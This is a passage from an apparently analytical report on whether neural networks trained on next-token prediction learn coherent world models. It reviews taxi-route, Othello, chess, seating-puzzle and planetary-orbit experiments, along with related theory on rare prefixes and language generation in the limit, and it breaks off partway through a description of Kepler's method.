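### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks could recover from detours. At each move, they had a fixed probability of replacing the network's choice with a random legal move, always leaving some way to reach the destination in time. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

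| Probability of a detour at each move | Shortest-path network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path routes average about 39 moves, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move, about 68 percent of routes would have no detour. The network's score of 0.69 therefore suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The random-walk network handled detours far better, but at a 75 percent chance per move, its score fell to 0.51 when the detours were the legal moves it ranked lowest.

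### Whether the map or the tracking is at fault

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the Manhattan tests in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. They trained a new network on the shortest paths and got a compression score of 0.108, close to the original 0.10. They also trained networks to predict eight tokens ahead, with an added objective that tied these predictions to the network's later activations. This raised the score only to 0.143.

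Longer training on random walks seems to help more. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a network that made six passes through the data instead of one scored 0.65 on compression, and 85 percent of its routes were valid with random detours at 75 percent of moves. Also training the network to predict its own next activations raised these figures to 0.71 and 95 percent. Some of the shortfall in 2024 may therefore be due to too little training.

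Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disputed the claim that the random-walk network's map is incoherent. They averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection. They then identified the current intersection on new routes by finding the average closest to the network's current activations, and were correct 99.7 percent of the time.

They also tested whether the network uses this information. In 200 cases, they edited the activations to move the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the move that leads from there to the destination 93 percent of the time. To look for streets, they inserted an intersection's representation, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of the streets they tested and in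 the top five for 93.3 percent.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal moves to the network tracking its position poorly. The network packs representations of thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the representation of a wrong intersection can become more active and favor a move that is legal only there.

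Routes go wrong mostly when they are already long and still far from their destination. States with at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 to go made up only 0.1 percent of states on routes like those in the training data. On the researchers' test routes, they made up 5.4 percent of states but accounted for 57 percent of the routes that went wrong.

The same problem affects the compression metric. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct intersection. They then kept a set of route pairs fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.167 for destinations more than 60 moves away. A low score can thus mean that the network made errors later in the continuation, even though its activations at the start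 correctly identified the intersection that both routes had reached.

Poor tracking may be only part of the explanation. When the researchers added the correct position to the activations after every move, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, still well short of 1. Their defense also covers only networks trained on random walks. In the shortest-path network, their method identified 12.7 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy, compared with 99.6 percent in the random-walk network. Using a trained probe on a shortest-path network, Vafa and colleagues had found the right intersection in 91 percent of cases, so the result also depends on the method used to read the activations.

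The random-walk network therefore represents the current state well and has learned much of the mechanism, but it gives incorrect continuations in some situations. The map drawn from its routes shows these errors, but it is poor evidence of the map inside the network.

### Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested two Othello networks that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games made of random legal moves. The two networks performed similarly on the older tests, but not on the new ones:

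| Measure | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games without detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Valid games with 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Valid games with 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |

In the Manhattan tests, too, training on random walks gave better results than training on routes chosen for a purpose. Strong Othello players avoid many legal moves, so predicting championship games requires little knowledge of what follows those moves. The test may also have been harder for the network trained on championship games, because the test boards came from 1,000 simulated random games, which probably include openings that strong players never use.

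The synthetic network's high scores show that a network trained only on next-token prediction can pass these tests. It still may not apply general rules of Othello, since a large enough collection of special cases like those Lin and colleagues found can produce nearly the same outputs.

A network can also get a high compression score while predicting illegal moves, because it still passes if it makes the same mistake after both prefixes. This may be why the score is so high even though Cao and colleagues found that OthelloGPT gives more probability to illegal moves late in the game.

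### Seating puzzles

The large language models had to reason about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "person A is in seat 1", rules out some of the six possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain.

For the compression metric, Vafa and colleagues gave a model two lists of statements that left the same arrangements possible. They then asked the model whether each of five further statements was consistent with each list. A pair of lists failed if the model's answers for the two lists differed on any of the five. The table shows results for five of the eight models, along with how often they solved puzzles in which the statements determined every seat.

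| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40 percent on compression, but their table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) a score of 0.53.

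GPT-4 solved every puzzle but failed about four in five compression tests. The compression test is harder because it often requires a model to consider several arrangements, while a solved puzzle has only one left. The scoring also magnifies errors, because each pair requires ten judgments and one inconsistent answer fails the pair. If a model's errors were independent, getting 84 percent of its judgments right would give a score of 0.21, and getting 94 percent right would give 0.53. An accuracy of 84 percent is still poor for a world with only six arrangements, but it is far from complete ignorance of the state.

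The logic puzzle results bear less directly on next-token prediction than those for Manhattan and Othello. The researchers had no access to the models' token probabilities, so they judged written answers that followed a chain of reasoning. Developers had also trained several of the models to follow instructions, not only to predict text. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

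### How far the scores depend on the method

The scores depend heavily on the probability threshold for accepting a token. Vafa and colleagues repeated the Manhattan tests on smaller samples with several thresholds. These are the results for the random-walk network:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
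| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the network accepts so many continuations that it hardly distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network's world model is incoherent at every threshold. No row is perfect, but at a threshold of 0.0001 the network comes fairly close on all three measures, while the shortest-path network scores only 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29. So the evidence that training on random walks works better is stronger than the evidence for any particular compression score.

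Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticize the threshold as ad hoc and propose a test without one. An opponent plays only legal chess moves and tries to lead a network into a position where the move it rates most likely is illegal. A network is *sound* if no sequence of legal moves leads to such a position.

None of the 24 chess networks they trained was sound. One, trained on ten million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, made an illegal move in 97 percent of games against an opponent that chose moves to maximize the probability of an illegal reply. The figure was 67 percent against an opponent that played random legal moves, and only 52 percent against one that used Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detours, always picking the move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Unlikely moves are therefore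 not necessarily the hardest for a network, and playing legally through such detours is weaker evidence of a sound world model than it may seem.

Soundness has drawbacks as a measure too. A single illegal move in a long game counts as a failure, and the test ignores legal moves that the network wrongly rules out. Balogh and Jelasity also found that a network can make an illegal move even when its activations contain enough information to rule it out. They used another opponent, which chose moves to make a probe misread the board from the network's activations. Of the illegal moves that this opponent provoked from the same network, 86 percent were also illegal on the board that the probe read.

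Vafa and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it applies only to deterministic finite automata. This excludes worlds with infinitely many states, such as a language in which brackets can be nested to any depth. Balogh and Jelasity's test can handle these worlds because it needs only a way to determine the valid next tokens after any valid sequence.

Nobody has an automaton for ordinary human text, or a list of which sentences can validly follow a given page. A dead character can't speak in most stories, but can in a ghost story. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) argues that extending the Myhill–Nerode approach to automata with probabilities would not solve this problem, because open-ended tasks have no unique correct answer. Vafa and colleagues expect the ideas behind compression and distinction to carry over to richer settings, but leave that to future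 work. Their seating puzzles avoid the problem by giving language models a tiny world with known rules, so the results can't establish how coherently the same models track situations in a novel or a newspaper.

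## Optimal on the training distribution, or on every possible prefix

A network can come very close to the minimum loss and still predict badly after rare prefixes, such as those created by detours or hostile opponents. The formula for expected loss shows how bad those predictions can be.

### What a small loss guarantees at one prefix

Let P(s) be the probability that a text begins with prefix s, and D(s) the divergence of the predictor from the source at that prefix. The avoidable loss per text is

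δ = Σ P(s) D(s)

None of the terms is negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and

D(s) ≤ δ / P(s)

The table applies this bound to a predictor whose avoidable loss is 0.001 nats per text. A nat, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. The last column assumes that only one token can follow the prefix.

| Probability of the prefix | Largest possible divergence (nats) | Lowest probability the predictor could give the only possible token |
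|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

At a prefix with a probability of one in a million, the bound does not constrain the prediction. A predictor that gave the right token a probability of one in a billion would have a divergence of only 21 nats there. To guarantee that the right token gets a probability of at least 0.9, the avoidable loss would have to be at most about 0.0000001 nats per text.

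Nearly every long prefix of ordinary text is far rarer than one in a million. At one bit per character, a typical opening of 100 characters has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound is useful only for large groups of prefixes. If a group of prefixes of the same length has a combined probability P, the predictor's average divergence over the group is at most δ/P. The bound can therefore be useful for a common kind of situation even if each prefix in the group is unique.

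The avoidable loss δ also adds up over the whole text. A predictor with an avoidable loss of 0.01 nats per token has a δ of 10 nats on 1,000-token texts. The bound then allows a divergence of 10 nats even at a prefix that every text begins with.

### Prefixes that never occur

If a prefix has probability zero, its conditional probabilities are undefined and the loss doesn't depend on what the predictor does there. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested how much freedom this leaves the predictor. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b.

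The researchers then gave the network prompts that break the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether its completions still obeyed the first, as adding "bb" to "abaa" would. On eight-letter prompts of this kind, the network's completions obeyed the first rule 43.7 percent of the time, while an untrained network's never did.

Reizinger and colleagues trained two more networks with an extra loss term, using helpful examples of such completions for one and misleading examples for the other. All three networks reached the same minimal test loss but completed the impossible prompts very differently. Since the loss can't explain the 43.7 percent, they attribute it to inductive bias.

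*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) explains that the ambiguity arises because many sets of conditional probabilities give the same probabilities for whole sequences. Solomonoff's mixture gives every computable sequence some probability, so it avoids undefined conditionals, but its predictions after an impossible event can depend on the choice of machine.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove that a near-optimal predictor can fail on prefixes that are merely rare. They consider in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. For a certain type of source whose optimal predictor can do this, they construct predictors that match the source arbitrarily closely but give the wrong answer after a long enough list of examples.

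Such a failure can raise the average loss very little. Suppose prompts of this kind begin one text in a million, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 where the source gives it 0.99. If there are only two possible answers, the error adds about 0.0000045 nats to the average loss per text. The proof shows that low loss does not guarantee in-context learning, but it does not show that training tends to produce models that lack it.

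### Nearly identical distributions against an opponent

Rare prefixes matter most when someone else chooses them. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who predicts an opponent's next move and responds to that prediction. The player's *regret* is how much more the player would have scored per round, on average, by playing the best fixed action in every round.

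For example, a model that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 is optimal for a coin that comes up 1 a third of the time. But a player who uses it to guess the next bit will nearly always guess 0, and an opponent who plays 1 every time will win almost every round.

Mohri and colleagues prove that a small change can protect any such model that can read the whole history. Their procedure keeps the model's predictions until the player's regret rises well above what chance would explain. From then on, it predicts from how often the opponent has made each move.

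This switch almost never happens on sequences that the original model would generate, so the old and new distributions are very close in total variation, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of sequences. For a game with two actions and 1,000 rounds, one choice of settings keeps this difference below two in a million.

The theorem thus gives pairs of nearly identical distributions where an opponent can exploit one but not the other. Every sequence in this setting has positive probability, so the difference does not depend on undefined conditional probabilities. The paper also points out that when two distributions are close enough, no training procedure can efficiently use samples to tell them apart.

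They tested the idea on small transformers that predicted sequences of 1,024 bits. The protected network's regret became negligible on all eight test sources. Its next-token probabilities differed from the original network's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.016 between two unprotected networks trained from different random starting points. Over whole sequences, the estimated total variation was 0.76, compared with 0.42 between the two unprotected networks, so the trained networks were much less alike than the theorem allows.

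### What an ideal predictor would score in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues compare their taxi networks with the true street map, which scores 1.00 on compression and distinction. But training rewards a network for predicting the routes in its data, which may omit many legal turns. A fairer comparison is with an ideal predictor of those routes, whose scores Vafa and colleagues do not calculate. The table and explanation that follow are this report's own analysis, based on their definitions and description of the data, not a measurement.

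| Training routes | Continuations the ideal predictor accepts | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | a single route | 1 | at most 1 divided by the number of sequences in the true boundary |
| Noisy shortest paths | routes that fit the traffic implied by earlier turns | can be below 1 | usually below 1 |
| Random walks | nearly all legal routes that can still arrive in time | 1 | close to 1 |

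In the shortest-path data, each origin and destination pair has exactly one route. After any prefix in the data, the ideal predictor therefore gives one token a probability of 1 and rejects every other legal turn. It accepts only the rest of that route, or an initial part of it.

The true boundary between two states never contains both a sequence and a longer version of it, so the ideal predictor can accept at most one sequence in the boundary. Suppose one intersection has streets to the north and east, and another has streets to the south and west. The boundary consists of "north" and "east", and the ideal predictor accepts only one of them, so its recall is 0.5. Recall would be even lower with a larger boundary.

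The ideal predictor can also score low on distinction precision. Suppose both intersections have streets to the north and east, but the shortest route goes north from one and east from the other. The predictor's boundary is then "north", which is a legal move from both intersections, so precision is 0. The ideal predictor predicts correctly in either case. The shortest-path network's low distinction scores, 0.35 for precision and 0.20 for recall, are therefore weak evidence that it predicts its own data badly.

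On compression, however, the ideal predictor scores 1 for prefixes that occur, while the trained network scored 0.10. The ideal score is 1 because the rest of a shortest route is itself the shortest route from the current intersection, so two routes that meet on the way to the same destination continue identically, apart from exact ties in length.

Some of that gap may still come from prefixes that never occur. Vafa and colleagues drew their test prefixes from random walks and kept those in which the network gave every token a probability above 0.01. Only true shortest routes would pass this filter with an ideal predictor, but other routes may also pass with a trained network, and its training data define no correct continuation for them.

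The noisy data also complicate compression. The routes come from 50 simulated traffic patterns, and a route's earlier turns can reveal which pattern produced it. Suppose two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, but the first includes a turn that only patterns 1 to 10 favor, and the second includes one that only patterns 11 to 50 favor. If patterns 1 to 10 favor going north from the intersection and the others favor going east, the ideal predictor scores 0 on this pair because it correctly infers the traffic and so accepts only "north" after the first route and only "east" after the second.

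For the noisy routes, the causal state thus includes information about the traffic as well as the intersection and destination. How often this lowers the ideal score depends on the 50 patterns. The noisy-path network's compression score of 0.05 is hard to interpret without calculating that frequency.

Random walks provide the fairest test. Each walk's turns and length are random, and the destination token names the place where it ended, so the ideal predictor's probabilities depend only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far. In the compression test, Vafa and colleagues always compare two prefixes of equal length, so the ideal predictor gives the same probabilities after both and scores 1 at any threshold. It may give some legal turns a probability below 0.01 when few moves remain, but the trained network's recall of 1.00 suggests that this rarely matters.

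The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 therefore does fall short of the optimum. Beckmann and colleagues report that rides typically start nine moves from their destination in the training data, compared with 32 in the test used to reconstruct the map. Positions late in a ride but still far from the destination make up only 0.1 percent of positions in the training data. An extra divergence of one nat at each of them would add 0.001 nats to the average loss per move.

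The same rarity explains the damage from detours. Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced move disturbs the network's record of the current position no more than an ordinary move does. Repeated forced moves cause trouble because they usually lead away from the destination, into situations that rarely appear in its training data.

### Chess opponents that play only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity searched directly for rare failures in their chess tests. They tested 24 networks, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets contained random legal games, numbering 500,000, two million and ten million. The three curated sets contained 500,000 high-quality games, eight million games between the chess engine Stockfish and other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

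One objective was ordinary next-token prediction. A second trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal next tokens. The remaining two were these same objectives with a board probe trained jointly with the network.

Each test began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the network's training data, and the opponent then played white. The opponent that maximized the probability of an illegal reply was the strongest.

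The network that broke the rules in 97 percent of games against this opponent was trained on ten million random games with ordinary next-token prediction. In normal test games, it chose a legal move 99.86 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, about 13 percent of games of average length would contain at least one. Against the strongest opponent, it wrongly predicted that the game was over in about half of all games and made an illegal move in about 45 percent.

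In the random data, any legal sequence of moves that can still finish within the 150-move limit has a positive probability, so an exactly optimal predictor would pass this test up to that limit. The failures depart from the optimum but barely affect the loss, because with about 30 legal moves per turn, a particular sequence of 20 random moves has a probability of roughly 3 in 10³⁰. An opponent can search among such sequences for the few that cause errors.

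Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 moves from the training data. Many networks became extremely unreliable past that length, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves. This cutoff doesn't explain the 97 percent figure, because the games behind that figure lasted only about 52 moves on average after the opening.

With ten million random games, training on all legal moves did extend the average game against the strongest opponent from 52 moves to 81, but 99 percent of these games still ended in a violation. Another 24 networks built on the LLaMA design gave similar overall results.

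The networks trained on large curated datasets looked much sounder at first. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these networks steered the game back toward familiar positions, so they replaced the usual openings with random legal ones. The table shows how often the ordinary next-token network trained on Lichess games made illegal moves.

| Opening | Opponent that plays random legal moves | Strongest opponent |
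|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 11% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The increase fits their suspicion, but it is weak evidence about optimal prediction. Human games almost never begin with 60 random moves, so even a nearly optimal predictor of human games could behave in many ways after them. The figures also complicate the finding from Manhattan and Othello that networks learn the rules better from random data. Even after 60 random moves, the Lichess network failed less often than the network trained on random games, which failed 97 percent of the time, though the comparison is rough because the openings differed.

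An optimal predictor of human games can even fail the test by predicting correctly. About 70 percent of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns after a blunder. After a blunder, the end of the game may therefore be the most likely next token, but Balogh and Jelasity count that prediction as a violation. When the opponent played the legal moves that the network rated most likely, the Lichess network broke the rules in 29 percent of games, mostly by predicting the end too early.

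They also examined whether the networks use the board that a probe finds in their activations. Training the probe together with the network barely improved soundness. In the last layer, the activation changes that would improve the probe were almost at right angles to those that would improve next-token prediction. Against the network trained on ten million random games, the opponent that tried to make the probe misread the board succeeded in 54 percent of games, less often than the opponent that moved at random.

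Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state their probes recover has little causal effect on the predictions in most of their networks. In the Othello experiments, by contrast, editing the recorded board changed the network's moves. But Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, where the network has nearly finished computing its move, so earlier layers could still have used a record of the board.

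### Generating without identifying

Balogh and Jelasity cite two theorems about learning from examples to justify testing only whether a network's moves are legal.

In 1967, E. Mark Gold described a game between a learner and an opponent. The opponent secretly chooses a language, which here means any set of strings, from a list that the learner knows. It then presents the strings of that language one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if every guess is correct from some point on. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language that a finite automaton can define.

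Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate the difficulty with numbers instead of strings. The possible languages are sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers that continue forever in one direction or both. The opponent proceeds as follows:

1. It presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "all whole numbers from 0 up". The learner must guess this at some point, because it might be the answer.
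2. The opponent then presents −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "all whole numbers from −1 up".
3. It repeats this with −2, −3 and so on.

If this continues forever, the opponent presents every whole number, so the correct answer is "all whole numbers", but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

Producing new members of the language is much easier. If the learner has seen 3 and 9, their difference, 6, must be a multiple of the spacing. The numbers 15, 21, 27 and so on therefore belong to the language, whatever the spacing is and whether or not the sequence extends downward. After seeing two different numbers, the learner can keep producing valid new ones forever without knowing which language they come from.

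Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such *generation in the limit* is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. From some point on, the learner produces only new, valid strings. It must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given language in the collection, but it gets no feedback on whether its own strings are valid.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why a learner can't rely on the obvious method of generating from the first language on the list that contains all the examples so far. If a language earlier on the list than the true one contains all of the true language's strings and some others, no example will rule it out, and the learner may produce invalid strings forever.

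Their algorithm avoids this by favoring smaller languages. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it, the learner keeps a sequence of languages that fit the examples, each contained in all the ones before it. After n examples, it generates from the last of these among the first n languages on the list. Eventually the true language joins the sequence permanently. Every language after it is contained in it, so the output is valid even though the learner never finds out which language is the true one.

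The learner may end up producing strings from an ever narrower part of the language. Similarly, a chess program that always replied from a small set of safe positions could make only valid moves while ignoring most legal ones. Such a learner lacks a world model in the sense of knowing all the valid continuations in every situation.

Gold's theorem does not prove that next-token training must leave a network in this position. The theorem assumes an adversary who chooses the order of the examples, so the learner gets no information from how often each string appears. In a language model's training text, frequencies carry a great deal of information. If the source of the text is computable, Solomonoff's mixture converges to the true probabilities. If that source also gives every valid continuation a positive probability, its optimal predictor accepts all of them.

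## Predicting orbits without recovering the law of gravitation

Researchers can also examine what a network has learned by giving it a new task and checking how it generalizes from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the 2025 study with the five-cell corridor. In their main case, they tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits accurately has learned Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, and Newton's law later explained them.

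### The inductive bias probe

A few examples leave many functions open, so every learner has to favor some over others. A network that has learned the corridor's cells should favor functions that depend only on the cell. The *inductive bias probe* tests this as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1. In the corridor, cells 1 and 3 might get 1 and the other cells 0.
2. Label 100 sequences according to the states they lead to.
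3. Fine-tune the network on these examples, which means training it further, so that it outputs labels instead of next tokens.
4. Record its predictions for new sequences.
5. Repeat all this 100 times with new labels, starting from the original network each time.

The probe then compares the predictions for pairs of sequences. Let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's prediction for sequence x, and φ(x) the state to which x leads. The scores for respecting and for distinguishing state are

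R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Neither score is enough alone, as with the compression and distinction metrics, because a network that outputs 1 for everything gets a perfect score for respecting state but doesn't distinguish between any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

### Results for the corridor and Othello

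They tested five network designs, each with and without earlier training on next-token prediction. After that training, every network's top prediction was legal at least 99 percent of the time. The table shows the probe's results for two designs.

| Network | Corridor, R-IB | Corridor, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
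| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

In the corridor, 100 labeled walks cover all five cells, so a learner that labeled each walk only by the cell where it ended would score close to 1 on both measures. The trained transformer scored far lower. If random guessing scores 0, its R-IB of 0.483 means that it gave two walks to the same cell the same label about 74 percent of the time. Scores were higher in shorter corridors. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* says the ability "faded fast" as the examples became more complex, although even a five-cell corridor is very simple.

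The Othello scores are harder to interpret. Next-token training left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, as if the network had learned nothing useful about the board. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same designs to report which player had more discs, prior next-token training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 percent. They report that networks with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, but the trained transformer did better than the untrained one despite its lower D-IB.

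One possible reason is that the probe's labels are arbitrary. All the test boards came from reorderings of a single ten-move opening, so many of them look alike. A learner that relied entirely on the board would still lose points on D-IB if it gave similar boards similar labels.

Vafa and colleagues also looked for what the networks use instead of the full state. The networks were more likely to give two different states the same label if the states had the same legal next moves. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for such pairs and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. The difference was in the same direction for all five designs in both settings. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still had the right set of legal moves.

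This suggests that next-token training favors the part of the state that matters for the next move. However, states with the same legal moves also tend to be similar in other ways, which weakens the evidence. In the corridor, cells 2, 3 and 4 are at most two steps apart, while the pairs with different legal moves include the two ends. A network that failed to distinguish nearby cells would produce the same pattern. The networks also separated many states with identical legal moves, which is necessary for predicting later moves exactly.

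### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, which gave 20 billion tokens. Each system had a star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass and up to ten planets, with masses from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's. Each sequence lists positions at intervals of either one week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. Each bin is about 0.014 AU, or 2 million kilometers, wide.

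A transformer with 109 million parameters predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,100 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

Vafa and colleagues then applied a version of the probe for numerical outputs. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They compared the network with an *oracle*, a simple learner given the true state as input. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

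Next they tested force directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, with the true force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. They then ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions, on five samples of 1,000 points:

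| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None resembles Newton's law, and three don't include the distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

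Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their description of the procedure suggests a simpler explanation, because the five samples appear to be random draws from one test set, with predictions from one fine-tuned network. A network with fixed weights computes a single function, and if no short formula fits that function well, the search can return a different poor fit for each sample. The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network uses a different law for each sample.

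They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in an orbit and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most predictions for the other points were poor. This small test is weak evidence about current models.

### Whether the orbits reveal a planet's mass

Newton's law includes the planet's mass, m₁, but a single planet's orbit hardly depends on it. Dividing the force by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration, G m₂ / r², which does not include m₁. A pebble and a planet that start at the same place with the same velocity follow nearly the same path around a star.

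There are two small exceptions. A planet pulls on its neighbors, but Vafa and colleagues left this out of the simulation. It also pulls on the star, which slightly changes the orbit's period. The period then depends on the sum of the two masses, m₁ + m₂, so with one planet and a star of unknown mass, we can infer at most that sum from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues describe the star's movement as negligible.

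A planet's mass therefore can't be inferred from the positions in the systems they used for the force test. Simulated masses vary by a factor of 10,000, and so does the force that is compatible with a given orbit. An optimal predictor of these sequences has no reason to keep track of this part of the Newtonian state. The effect on the tests varies:

- The linear functions in the probe are probably not affected much. Measured in solar masses, a planet's mass is at most 0.001, so it adds almost nothing to the output unless the researchers rescaled it.
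- In the test with our solar system, the researchers divided the forces on each orbit by the largest one, which removes the planet's mass. The network's failure here can't be due to missing information about mass.
- In the test of force strength, they kept the original values but included two labeled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. These labels supply the missing information. If the force is 8 units at distance 1, Newton's law implies that it is 2 units at distance 2, whatever the masses are.

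The second test barely measures knowledge of the inverse-square law, though. The Earth's orbit is so close to a circle that the rescaled force on it stays between about 0.94 and 1. The task is mostly to give the direction of the Sun, which follows from the planet's position, so a network that gets the direction wrong has failed at something simpler than the law of gravitation.

The third test favors the oracle, which receives both masses as inputs. The network must store a separate constant for each of 1,000 test systems during fine-tuning and recall it from the orbit alone. If the network predicts poorly, it could be because it didn't learn the inverse-square law or because it didn't memorize the constants.

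Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass that orbit their common center. Here the orbits do determine both masses, because the ratio of the distances from the center gives the ratio of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give their sum. The network still failed, and the symbolic regression returned m₁/exp(r). Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures.

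But many of the weekly sequences in this version would have contained little evidence of gravity. The bodies had at most a hundredth of the Sun's mass, so they moved slowly. If the orbits were as large as before, two typical bodies 21 AU apart would take about 960 years to complete one orbit. Over 500 weekly observations, gravity would bend each path by only about 0.02 AU, or between one and two bins.

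### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the failure to fine-tuning. They replicated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but kept its weights fixed and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05.

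They also found that fine-tuning made the planets' speed and distance harder to read from the network, while the star's mass remained readable. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the Sun's mass.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide information a network had before, but not that the original network used Newton's law to predict orbits. The baselines for the orbit probe don't include a network with random weights, and the formula Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe adds another function of distance and star mass to the 1/r² term. Their result is compatible with that of Vafa and colleagues, who measured how a network learns a new task rather than what a probe can read from it.

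### Two descriptions of the same orbit

Even perfect orbit predictions would not show that a network uses Newton's law, because Kepler's description gives the same predictions. For a single planet around a fixed star, Kepler's method works like this:

1. Use the earlier positions to find the ellipse's size a, its eccentricity e (0 for a circle, closer to 1 for a longer ellipse) and its orientation.
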